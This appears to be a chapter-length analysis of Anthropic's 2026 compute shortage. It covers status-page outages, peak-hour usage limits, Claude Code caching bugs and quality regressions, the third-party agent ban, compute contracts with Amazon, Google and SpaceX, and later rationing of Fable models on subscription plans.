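Anthropic's status page lists 24 incidents from 17 to 31 March, and only three of those 15 days had none. Two incidents on 17 March affected only people on the free plan. Users couldn't log in on 18, 19 and 22 March. Cowork sessions lost their connection from 25 March until Anthropic closed the incident two days later, though restarting the desktop app fixed the problem. On 29 March a faulty release broke a related feature called Dispatch.

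The longest outage of the period, on 27 March, lasted nine and a half hours and caused errors in Opus 4.6 and then Sonnet 4.6. The postmortem in Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes it to poor network performance, which disrupted communication between parts of the system that serves the models. Anthropic restored service by moving the work to healthy machines. This required spare capacity, but Anthropic did not cite a capacity shortage as the cause of the outage.

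Anthropic also gave an error rate during this incident, which it rarely does. At 13:34 UTC, about 0.4% of requests to Opus 4.6 were failing, which the company still called high. At that rate, if errors were random and Claude Code did not retry, an agent making 41 calls would complete them all 85% of the time.

On 31 March the status page showed 90-day uptime of 98.89% for claude.ai, 99.04% for the API and 99.27% for Claude Code, equivalent to about 24, 21 and 16 hours of downtime. Claude Code, the product most often blamed for the strain, was therefore more reliable than claude.ai, perhaps because programmers who are already logged in can keep working when the website fails.

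Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) lists 49 incidents in April, only slightly fewer than the 55 IsDown counted in February. At least one incident was open during 44 of April's 720 hours. Pingoru and IsDown may count incidents differently, so the lower number is weak evidence of improvement.

### The peak-hour limits

Anthropic first tried to move demand out of the busy hours by raising limits at other times. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled the five-hour allowance except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. The offer covered Claude Code, Cowork and ordinary chat on the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), the extra use did not count towards the weekly limit. Customers could therefore work as usual in the morning and do more in the evening, so the offer may have increased off-peak use without reducing peak demand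 much.

On 26 March, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic announced on X that users of the Free, Pro and Max plans would now use up their five-hour limits faster on weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific. Weekly limits stayed the same. MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* quotes the full statement, which gives the reason as "to manage growing demand for Claude". This is much clearer evidence of a shortage than most of the outages, since a company with spare computing capacity during those hours would have no reason to restrict paying customers.

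Shihipar did not say how much faster users would go through their allowance. If an hour's work during peak hours counted as an hour and a half, a session allowance that used to last five hours would run out after three hours and twenty minutes at the same pace.

He expected about 7% of users to hit session limits they would not have hit before. Pro subscribers, who have the smallest paid allowance, would notice most. Only about 2% of those on the $200 plan would see a real difference, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported from his thread.

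The burden also depended on where a customer lived. In New York the peak ran from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m., covering five hours of a nine-to-five day. It covered two hours of the working day in California and none in Tokyo, where it began at 9 p.m. British customers saw conflicting hours, because Shihipar gave them as 1 to 7 p.m. GMT and the promotion page listed noon to 6 p.m. The promotion page was right for that week, and Shihipar's hours matched British clocks once they went forward on 29 March.

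Many customers objected more to how they learned of the change than to the change itself. They heard about it from one employee's posts, after days of unanswered complaints. One customer called it a rug pull. The promotion page had also promised that limits would return to standard levels "at all hours" after 28 March, and Anthropic broke that promise two days before that date. At about the same time, OpenAI reset everyone's Codex limits, which made Anthropic look worse by comparison.

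### Why moving work off the peak helps

A provider has to own enough chips for its busiest hours, so it can gain a lot by moving work even if customers do exactly as much in total. Suppose that a service can process 100 units of work an hour. It receives 95 an hour during a six-hour peak and 55 an hour for the rest of the day, which adds up to

6 × 95 + 18 × 55 = 1,560 units.

Now suppose that customers move 15 units an hour out of the peak and spread them evenly over the other 18 hours. The peak falls to 80 units an hour and the rest rises to 60, and the total is still

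6 × 80 + 18 × 60 = 1,560 units.

In the simple queue described earlier, where a job takes S / (1 − ρ) on average, the time falls from 20S to 5S in the peak and rises from 2.2S to 2.5S outside it. Averaged over all the day's work, it falls from 8.7S to 3.3S. Customers moved less than 6% of the day's work. If they had moved none, the company would have needed 19% more chips to bring peak utilisation down to 80%.

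The numbers are invented, and the effect is less dramatic in a service with thousands of chips. But the gain still occurs there, because an extra job delays many others near full load and hardly any at a quiet hour.

Moving work to the night uses spare capacity only if the chips would otherwise be idle then. If Anthropic uses them for research or training at night, a customer's overnight job displaces some of that work. Not all customers' work can wait, either. Shihipar advised people to shift "token-intensive background jobs", which is sensible for an agent that can run unattended, but a programmer in New York who is fixing a bug with colleagues in the morning can't wait until midnight, so for them the new rule simply reduced how much they could use.

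When someone using an agent hits a session limit and returns more than an hour later, the cached context has usually expired. The servers then have to process it again, which offsets some of the computing the limit saved.

### The caching bugs

The peak-hour rule can't fully explain why customers ran out so quickly in March. Complaints began on 23 March, three days before the announcement, and some described allowances running out far faster than any plausible peak-hour rate. MacRumors reported that one subscriber on the $200 plan saw usage jump from 21% to 100% of the session limit on a single prompt. Others used up five-hour sessions in an hour or two on work that had never caused trouble before.

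Bugs in the prompt cache better explain the extreme cases. On the fiftieth call of the example session in the chapter on server load, the input costs about 7 cents at API prices when the cache works and 68 cents when it fails. Anthropic doesn't publish how it converts tokens into a share of a subscriber's allowance, but if the conversion roughly follows its API prices, a cache failure makes that call use about ten times as much of the allowance. In a conversation of 900,000 tokens, which the newer models could hold, one failure makes the servers process about eight times as much text as in the example.

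Less than a month before the March complaints, Anthropic had reset customers' limits because of one such bug. *Claude Code Cache Bug Analysis* (ice-ice-bear, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes two more. The first affected the standalone version of Claude Code, which replaced a marker in the text it sent, so the text no longer matched the stored results. People who had installed Claude Code through npm, a service for distributing JavaScript programs, were not affected. The second appeared when a user resumed an earlier session. Claude Code then sent the entire conversation without any benefit from the cache, at up to 20 times the expected cost. Version 2.1.91 seems to have fixed both. Users can investigate such bugs because Claude Code's logs show how much of the input came from the cache.

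Anthropic introduced another bug on 26 March, the same day as the peak-hour announcement. It cleared parts of the conversation that the cache needed, and it lasted until 10 April. A customer whose allowance drained quickly on the morning of 27 March could have been seeing the effect of the new rule, the bug or both. The rule applied only on weekday mornings, Pacific time, and did not affect the weekly allowance, while a cache bug could drain the weekly allowance too, at any time of the week.

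Anthropic's explanation for the drain changed during April. Early in the month, Lydia Hallie of Anthropic said the main reasons were the tighter peak-hour limits and very long conversations. She said the company had fixed some bugs but none had led to incorrect billing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. She suggested using Sonnet, since Opus used up limits about twice as fast, and starting new sessions instead of continuing old ones. On 23 April, Anthropic wrote that it believed the 26 March bug had led to the reports that limits were draining too fast.

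Neither account is complete. Hallie gave hers while that bug was probably still active, and the bug can't explain complaints that started three days before Anthropic released it. The bugs that ice-ice-bear describes may account for some of those complaints. Her point about billing could be true and still miss what had upset people, because the meter may have counted every token correctly while the software made the servers process far more tokens than the job needed.

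The episode is odd because Anthropic monitors its cache closely. In February, Willison (2026) quoted Shihipar as saying that the company built all of Claude Code around caching, that a high share of cached input let it offer more generous limits, and that it declared an incident when the share fell too low. The bug of 26 March affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so it may have barely changed the overall share.

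### OpenClaw and the $20 plan

On the evening of Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover third-party agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source project that had gone viral in January. The rule took effect the next day. Customers could still run OpenClaw on Claude's models, but they had to pay through the API or "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go charge on top of the subscription. Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all third-party agents within weeks, according to The Next Web (2026).

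Anthropic now cited capacity, whereas in January it had mostly cited its terms of service when it blocked programs that imitated Claude Code. Cherny wrote that the company was working hard to meet increased demand and that its subscriptions "weren't built for" the way people used these tools.

Outside agents can add to the load on Anthropic's servers even though a subscriber has the same weekly limit whichever program uses it up. A flat price works only if most customers stay well below their limits, and Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes power users who want agents that run constantly. An outside agent may also use the cache less efficiently than a program that Anthropic designed around it, so the same task would need more computation.

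Extra usage runs on the same chips as subscription usage, so the rule relieved the servers only if the higher price made people use less. It also gave customers a reason to prefer Anthropic's own agents. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the rule a betrayal of open-source developers.

The Next Web put the cost increase at up to 50 times for thousands of users. At the top of that range, a $20 monthly bill would become $1,000. That figure must apply to the heaviest users, since the Hacker News customer with $1,800 of use on a $200 plan would have paid nine times as much. Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid extra usage, according to a repost on longform.social.

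Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that by mid-May Anthropic had replaced its ban on using subscriptions for outside agents, allowing them back onto its paid plans with a separate monthly credit to pay for them. The credit caps what an always-on agent can cost the company without changing the rest of the subscription. Anthropic also removed the peak-hour limits in May.

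In April Anthropic also ran a test in which it showed Claude Code as absent from the $20 Pro plan. Removing it would have made the $100 Max plan the cheapest individual subscription with Claude Code. This would have been a less selective way to reduce server load than the peak-hour limits, because it would have excluded light weekend users as well as heavy users at peak hours. Anthropic did not remove its agents from Pro in the long run, since Cowork, which shares Claude Code's foundations, is now part of every paid plan.

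### Did Anthropic weaken Claude to save computing power?

Some users complained about limits, and others said the quality of Claude Code's work had declined. Many suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening its models to save compute. The suspicion seemed reasonable because the company was visibly short of capacity and models use less compute when they think less.

Anthropic replied on 23 April with a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company denied that it ever intentionally degrades its models and traced the complaints to three changes in the software around them. The changes affected Claude Code, Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit developers use to build their own agents. The API was not affected.

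The first change was to reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers or acts. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside the program and let users switch back, but most stayed on the default. After more complaints, it restored the higher setting on 7 April and called its earlier decision "the wrong tradeoff".

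The second was the caching bug of 26 March. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. When a user returned after more than an hour, the request would miss the cache anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once at that point to reduce processing. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead deleted it on every later turn of the session, keeping only the most recent block. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so users saw it repeat itself and pick strange tools. The deletions also changed text that the cache had stored, so the servers had to process some of the conversation again each time, wasting tokens.

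The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers, who needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change arrived with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model was wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model, to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm. In one of a wider set of tests run during the investigation, performance dropped by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) reports this as a 3% drop in quality, which is a little too broad for a result from a single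 test.

All three changes would have reduced the number of tokens that the servers had to process or generate, but only in the first did Anthropic knowingly accept worse answers for speed. In the second, it meant to discard old reasoning to make restarts cheaper and faster, but a programming mistake caused most of the loss of quality. In the third, it wanted shorter output and wrongly thought that quality would not suffer.

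Even the intended version of the second change had critics. A Hacker News user, 6keZbCECT2uB, objected that he often left a session for hours or days intending to return to it with its full context. Cherny answered that resuming such a session misses the cache for every message in it, which uses a disproportionate number of tokens. InfoQ also describes the change as an attempt to cut costs. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how much the returning user values the old reasoning.

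Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the problems users complained about were real but that the models themselves were not to blame. That is fair, though customers may not care much about the distinction. Anthropic's denial and the users' complaint can both be true, because lowering the default effort gives most people worse answers without changing the model.

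Outsiders can't check Anthropic's motives, but its next steps count against the suspicion that it was quietly weakening its product to save chips. Anthropic restored high effort in April while the peak-hour limits were still in force, and it set the default for Opus 4.7 higher still, at a level called "xhigh". The shortage may still have made medium effort more attractive in March. Anthropic wrote that the lower setting also helped users get more out of their limits, which were tight because capacity was short.

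None of the three errors was active between 10 and 16 April, so anyone who found Claude Code worse that week was noticing something else or ordinary variation. Two errors overlapped between 26 March and 7 April, and a programmer who returned to a session after a break could get a model that thought less and had also lost its notes from earlier in the session.

Anthropic's employees had been slow to notice partly because many used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. The company promised to put more of them on the public version, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to release changes that might reduce intelligence gradually. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which restored some of the allowance the bug had drained but also allowed everyone to use the servers more.

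## Why Anthropic ran short of computing power and how it bought more

Anthropic had largely decided by spring 2025 how many chips it would have in spring 2026. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Most of the chips serving customers in spring 2026 must therefore have come from orders the company placed in 2024 and 2025, when it couldn't know how many people would be running agents.

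Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers last much longer than its customers' commitments to it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes this mismatch, drawing on the prospectus Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic must pay cloud companies much of what it has promised them even if its customers use Claude very little, and many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has tried to reduce the risk by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

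Buying too much compute could bankrupt Anthropic, but buying too little forces it to ration what it has, as it did in March.

### Amodei's argument for caution

Amodei explained his approach in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought it was inconsistent. Amodei expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel argued that such a system would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected it that soon should buy as much compute as possible.

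Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Even if an AI discovered cures for most diseases, companies would still have to manufacture the drugs and get them approved. He thought revenue might lag behind the technology by one or two years, or conceivably five.

He gave an example. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion within a year and $1 trillion within two. To be ready, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years, long before it had the revenue. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would be $250 billion after two years, a quarter of the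 yearly compute bill.

Amodei had bought enough compute for strong growth but not for "the full 10x a year", and accepted that Anthropic might have more demand than it could serve. He criticised unnamed competitors for ordering huge amounts without working out the risk. He argued that Anthropic could forecast its revenue better than a consumer company because businesses are less fickle. The prospectus shows that many business customers can leave at short notice, though they may well be steadier than consumers.

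The trillion-dollar example explains why a company wouldn't bet everything on a trend, but not how much caution was right. Nobody was offering Anthropic that much compute, and Amodei pointed out that the $10 trillion worth he imagined ordering for 2027 did not exist. In practice, Anthropic had to choose between somewhat larger and smaller orders, and a somewhat larger order that proved unnecessary would have cost far less than the one he imagined.

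### What happens when the forecast is wrong

Amodei also used a simplified model in which an AI company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for inference. Each dollar spent on inference brings in three dollars of revenue, so the company takes in $150 billion and makes a $50 billion profit.

The company has to choose the total in advance, but customers' demand then determines how much is left for research. If customers need x billion dollars' worth of inference, the profit in billions is

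3x − 100,

and research gets the remaining 100 − x. If customers need $75 billion of inference instead of $50 billion, profit rises to $125 billion but research gets only $25 billion. If they need $25 billion, research gets $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion. Amodei said the company would be unprofitable if demand fell below $50 billion, but in his own example it breaks even at about $33 billion. He had warned that the numbers were only illustrative.

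In this model, customers run short only after the company has moved all its research chips to serving them. Anthropic rationed customers while it was still training new models, so part of the shortage came from how it divided its compute. Kahn reports from the prospectus that in the first half of 2026, serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion, while computing and infrastructure for research and development cost $9.7 billion. These accounting categories may not match the use of the chips exactly, but research clearly got a large share.

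Anthropic still had a reason to use some of its chips for training. Amodei told Patel that a company that stopped training new models would fall behind and lose its customers. A programmer who hit a limit in March might have wanted more chips for Claude Code that day, but would also have wanted Anthropic's next model to be better than OpenAI's.

### The criticism that Anthropic bought too little

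OpenAI used the shortage as an argument to investors. In April 2026 it sent them a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The memo measured compute by the electrical power that data centres can draw. OpenAI had gone from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026. Kim agreed with OpenAI, adding that Claude now often went down.

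The Decoder reported that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, made the same criticism in a memo to staff. She called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a strategic mistake and wrote that customers were noticing the resulting throttling, patchy availability and lower reliability.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this argument. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) notes that OpenAI sent the investor memo while Anthropic was gaining ground and shortly after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model, Mythos. The figures for Anthropic were a competitor's estimates. Even if they were right, OpenAI had only about 36% more compute in 2025 and far more users to serve, so the totals don't show which company had more compute to spare.

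The companies' actions in March are better evidence for OpenAI's side. Anthropic restricted use at peak hours while OpenAI reset the limits on Codex, so OpenAI probably had more spare capacity for that kind of work. Dresser's point about throttling was fair, but she blamed too much of Anthropic's poor reliability on a lack of compute. A configuration error, a bad deployment and a slow network had caused several of Anthropic's longest failures.

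Amodei's fear of bankruptcy also assumes that a company couldn't get rid of compute it didn't need. He worried that customers would be slow to pay for AI in general, in which case every AI company would have spare chips at the same time and few would want to rent them. But SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, later rented spare chips to Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US securities regulator it could easily redeploy the capacity to others if Anthropic left, because such chips were scarce. A company that overbought in early 2026 could thus have recovered much of its money.

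### Tenfold growth planned and 80-fold growth seen

At Anthropic's developer conference in San Francisco on 6 May 2026, Amodei said the company had had "difficulties with compute" because it had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year and instead "saw 80x". According to VentureBeat, the 80-fold figure was the annualised growth of revenue and usage in the first quarter.

Annualised growth is what a year's growth would be if the quarter's pace continued. If revenue grows by a factor g in one quarter, it grows by g⁴ in four such quarters. An annualised factor of 80 therefore means

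g = 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0,

so use and revenue roughly tripled in three months. The planned tenfold growth would have meant a factor of

10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8.

After one quarter, demand was about 1.7 times as high as planned. Anthropic had grown as much in three months as it would have in almost six at the planned tenfold rate. Even if growth had then returned to that rate, chips arriving on the original schedule would have come nearly three months too late to meet demand. To catch up, Anthropic needed either extra chips at short notice or a period of slower growth.

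Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in the first sentence of *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* that the figure is annualised, but the headline omits this. Eighty-fold growth in one quarter would have taken Anthropic's run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion. VentureBeat also overstated the forecast error, writing in a chart caption that growth had exceeded the forecast by a factor of eight. That factor compares two annual rates, and Anthropic had been growing at the higher one for only a quarter.

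Anthropic's revenue figures fit Amodei's statement well. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to above $30 billion on 6 April (Anthropic, 2026). Tenfold yearly growth would have brought it to only about $16 billion by the end of March.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI argued that the $30 billion figure was about $8 billion too high because Anthropic counted the full price of sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, including the share those companies keep. Even if OpenAI was right, Anthropic may have counted the $9 billion the same way, in which case the growth factor would change much less than the totals.

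Revenue is a weaker guide to how many tokens the servers had to process, because subscribers pay a flat price and API customers who switch to a more expensive model pay more for the same number of tokens. Amodei said usage had also grown, but gave no separate figure for it.

His February and May statements are also a little hard to reconcile. In February he said that Anthropic's purchases would not cover tenfold growth, and in May he said it had planned for tenfold growth. Both may be true, since in February he was talking mainly about compute for 2027. But if Anthropic had been equally cautious in buying compute for 2026, it would have run short even if its forecast had been correct, and the surprise in the first quarter would have made an expected shortage worse.

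### The contracts from late 2025 to May 2026

Anthropic announced five large contracts or investments in about six months. The table gives the announcement dates, which may be slightly later than the signing dates.

| Partner | Announced | Size | When usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack | November 2025 | $50 billion of data centres in the United States | Not stated |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | 18 November 2025 | $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, plus up to 1 gigawatt | Not stated |
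| Google and Broadcom | 6 April 2026 | About 3.5 or 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Amazon | 20 April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts, for more than $100 billion over ten years | Some by the end of June 2026, nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year |
| SpaceX | 6 May 2026 | More than 300 megawatts, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips | Within the month |

Anthropic (2025) announced the Microsoft and Nvidia contract along with both companies' plans to invest in Anthropic. Anthropic at first said only that its contract with Google and Broadcom, which covers Google's own AI chips, would provide several gigawatts. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts, while Anthropic later listed it as 5. The contract added to Anthropic's October 2025 purchase of Google chips, which may explain the difference.

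When Anthropic announced the Amazon contract, it wrote that its growth had put an "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure. It said consumer growth in particular had affected reliability and performance for the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans, especially at peak hours. It promised "meaningful compute" from Amazon within three months.

In its admission, Anthropic did not mention API customers, who also had outages that spring but pay for every token. When a subscriber runs Claude Code for an extra hour within the plan's limits, Anthropic uses more computing power but earns no more revenue. A company short of chips therefore has a financial reason to restrict subscribers first, as Anthropic did with its peak-hour rule in March. Anthropic also blamed consumers in general, without distinguishing people who chatted with Claude from those who ran Claude Code on a Max plan.

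The Amazon contract countered OpenAI's forecast that Anthropic would stay behind. The technology news site GeekWire called it a direct rebuttal of OpenAI's criticism, and Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) also presented it as a counter-attack. But OpenAI had also accused Anthropic of having bought too little computing power, and Anthropic's rush to sign contracts in April, when customers were already running into limits, makes that accusation more believable.

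The contracts made Anthropic more dependent on its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it compute, own stakes in it and develop AI products of their own. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic reduces this risk somewhat by running Claude on several kinds of chip, which lets it move work between suppliers. It spent years developing the software for this, which also helped it use new capacity quickly.

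### Why Colossus 1 mattered

Anthropic could use SpaceX's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, much sooner than most of its other new capacity. Colossus 1 was already running, and it had Nvidia chips, which Anthropic already used. The Google and Amazon contracts together came to about 10 gigawatts, more than thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1, but VentureBeat reported that most of the capacity from Anthropic's other deals would not arrive until late 2026 or early 2027.

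SpaceX had capacity to spare partly because its own chatbot, Grok, had not attracted enough users to fill it. Another reason was that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). These problems matter most when a company trains one model across several sites, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. For inference, a group of chips in one building can answer a call without exchanging data with another site. Colossus 1 could therefore still suit Anthropic, which planned to use it mainly to serve Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

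Musk was an unlikely supplier. In February he had written that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization", but after spending time with its senior staff he said they had impressed him.

If Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of compute in 2025, as OpenAI estimated, the 300 megawatts from Colossus 1 added about a fifth. If Anthropic had been using half of its compute for inference, as in Amodei's example, and used all the new chips to serve customers, its compute for inference would have grown by about 43%. This was a large increase for one month, but at tenfold yearly growth, demand would use it up in less than two months. Anthropic soon needed more, and its compute chief, Tom Brown, announced that the company would add chips at the newer Colossus 2 throughout June.

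### The price and the notice period

SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity was being added (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments come to nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The full fee would have been half of Anthropic's revenue at its April run rate of about $2.5 billion a month.

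Anthropic seems to have paid a high price for speed. The fee covered about 325,000 chips at the two Colossus sites, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is roughly $3,800 per chip per month. If all the chips draw as much power as those in Colossus 1, they need about 440 megawatts, and the price is about $34 billion a year per gigawatt. Amodei had told Patel that a gigawatt costs on the order of $10 to $15 billion a year, though he was doing the sums in his head. The newer chips at Colossus 2 probably draw more power, which would make the price per gigawatt lower. Even if every chip drew 50% more power, Anthropic would be paying about $23 billion a year per gigawatt.

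In return for the high price, Anthropic got a short commitment. After the first three months, either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after about six months, having paid at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the reported total. This made the agreement much safer than a ten-year contract if demand was lower than expected.

The same clause let SpaceX, a competitor, take the chips back. Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, so Anthropic may have been willing to commit for longer. By late October the two companies had expanded the agreement and postponed the earliest date for ending it.

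### What changed for users on 6 May

Anthropic announced the SpaceX agreement and higher usage limits together on 6 May. It made three changes that day:

- It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on the Pro, Max and Team plans and on Enterprise plans with a fixed price per user.
- It ended the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code on the Pro and Max plans.
- It raised the API's rate limits for Opus models "considerably".

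The announcement did not mention the weekly limit. Programmers who had been hitting the five-hour limit on busy days could now do twice as much in each session, but customers who regularly used up their weekly allowance could only use it up sooner. Doubling the five-hour limit would have increased the load by much less than double, because most customers probably stayed below the old limit.

### How far this shows that compute was the constraint

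The changes of 6 May suggest that Anthropic had been short of compute. It had cited growing demand when it introduced the peak-hour rule, and it withdrew the rule for paying individuals when it secured more chips. In the announcement, it said the SpaceX agreement and its other recent contracts had made the higher limits possible. It had also agreed to pay a competitor $1.25 billion a month, which it would have had little reason to do if its own chips were idle. SemiAnalysis had forecast in February that a lack of compute would slow the company's growth.

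The timing is not conclusive, because the higher limits took effect at once, while Anthropic expected the Colossus 1 chips "within the month". Most of those chips can't have been serving customers yet. Amazon's new capacity may have helped, since some of it was due in the second quarter. Anthropic could also have used some of its research chips to serve customers for a few weeks, knowing that replacements were coming. It also had a competitive reason to raise limits quickly, because some subscribers were already cancelling.

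Amodei's explanation also made the company look good, since too much demand is easier to admit to than careless engineering. More chips would not have fixed the caching bug that had made Claude Code's answers worse in March and April.

His figures also explain the strain in spring better than they explain the overload that Mowshowitz reported on 15 January. At the 80-fold rate, demand would have grown by about 20% in the first fifteen days of the year, compared with 10% under the plan, so it would have been about 9% above the planned level. The real gap was probably smaller, because growth sped up later. Run-rate revenue rose by $5 billion between the end of December and February, and by another $16 billion by April. But a small gap can matter when servers are nearly full. In the simple queue, 9% more demand on a service running at 90% of capacity raises utilisation to 98% and makes the average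 job take about five times as long.

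## Demand, capacity and reliability from June to December 2026

Anthropic ended its peak-hour limits in May 2026, but it still did not have enough chips to include its next model in subscriptions indefinitely. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, which was stronger and more expensive than its Opus models. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), the Pro, Max and Team plans would include the model until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy pay-as-you-go usage credits to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to the plans.

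Anthropic was now rationing use of one model instead of use during certain hours, and programmers would have to choose between Opus 4.8 and paying by the token for Fable 5. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic advertised this price as less than half that of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that few customers could use, and didn't mention Opus.

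### How Fable 5 stayed on the plans

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 shortly after the launch following export controls, so the withdrawal isn't evidence of a capacity shortage. When the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. Anthropic promised to make it a standard part of the plans "as soon as capacity allows", according to the website Noqta (2026).

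Android Authority (2026) reported that Anthropic extended the 7 July deadline to 12 July with only hours left. Anthropic then extended it to 19 July and kept Claude Code's weekly limits 50% higher until then, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic extended free promotional access to its Claude Fable 5 AI model* (2026).

One day before the last deadline, Anthropic dropped its plan to remove the model. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reported that from 20 July, the Max plans and the more expensive Team seats would permanently include Fable 5 for up to half of the weekly limit. Subscribers on Pro and the cheaper Team seats would need credits to use it and got a one-time $100 credit. An agent can use that up quickly, as Willison (2026) had used about $149 worth of Fable on a single release of one of his programs earlier in July.

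The limit of one half is stricter than it sounds, because Fable uses up the allowance faster than other models. If the rate follows API prices, a weekly allowance that covers 100 million tokens with Opus 4.8 would cover only 50 million with Fable. A subscriber who uses half the allowance on each model would get 25 million Fable tokens and 50 million Opus tokens, a quarter fewer in total than with Opus alone. The servers' work may not fall by as much, because a Fable token probably takes more computing than an Opus token.

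Willison thought competition had forced Anthropic to promise subscribers Fable. The company had originally wanted to see how much demand and compute it would have before making that promise. But OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considered in the same class as Fable, and temporarily removed its five-hour limit for paying users. He asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model, and wondered whether Anthropic would have to train less to free up chips for it.

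The repeated deadlines also made demand harder to measure. Willison wrote that many people were losing sleep to make the most of Fable 5 before it disappeared. Others, including Willison, rationed their use. He told Claude Code to hand simpler programming jobs to weaker models, and his Fable allowance then shrank more slowly. Anthropic therefore saw how people used a model they expected to lose within days, which may be quite different from how they use one they can keep.

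By early December Anthropic had released two more Fable models, 5.1 and 5.2, on the same terms. *Claude Fable models on your plan* lists them as standard on the Max and Ultra plans, where subscribers could still use them for up to half of their weekly limit. Pro subscribers still had to buy credits, although Anthropic gave eligible paid plans some extra usage for a limited time after it launched Fable 5.2.

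Anthropic did not restore Fable to all the plans that had included it in June. This is weak evidence of a continuing shortage, because a company with plenty of chips might also reserve its best model for customers who pay more. The Ultra plan, which has no five-hour limit, is evidence against one, because Anthropic would have been unwise to sell it if it still expected to run short of capacity every weekday morning.

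### Failures after the summer

Claude still had outages in the autumn. At 00:57 UTC on 22 September, Anthropic reported errors on Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and the related Mythos 5.1. Twenty minutes later, it had identified the cause. By 01:35 the Fable and Mythos models were working normally again but Opus 5 was not, according to Anthropic's *Claude Status*. Anthropic did not name the cause in any of these updates.

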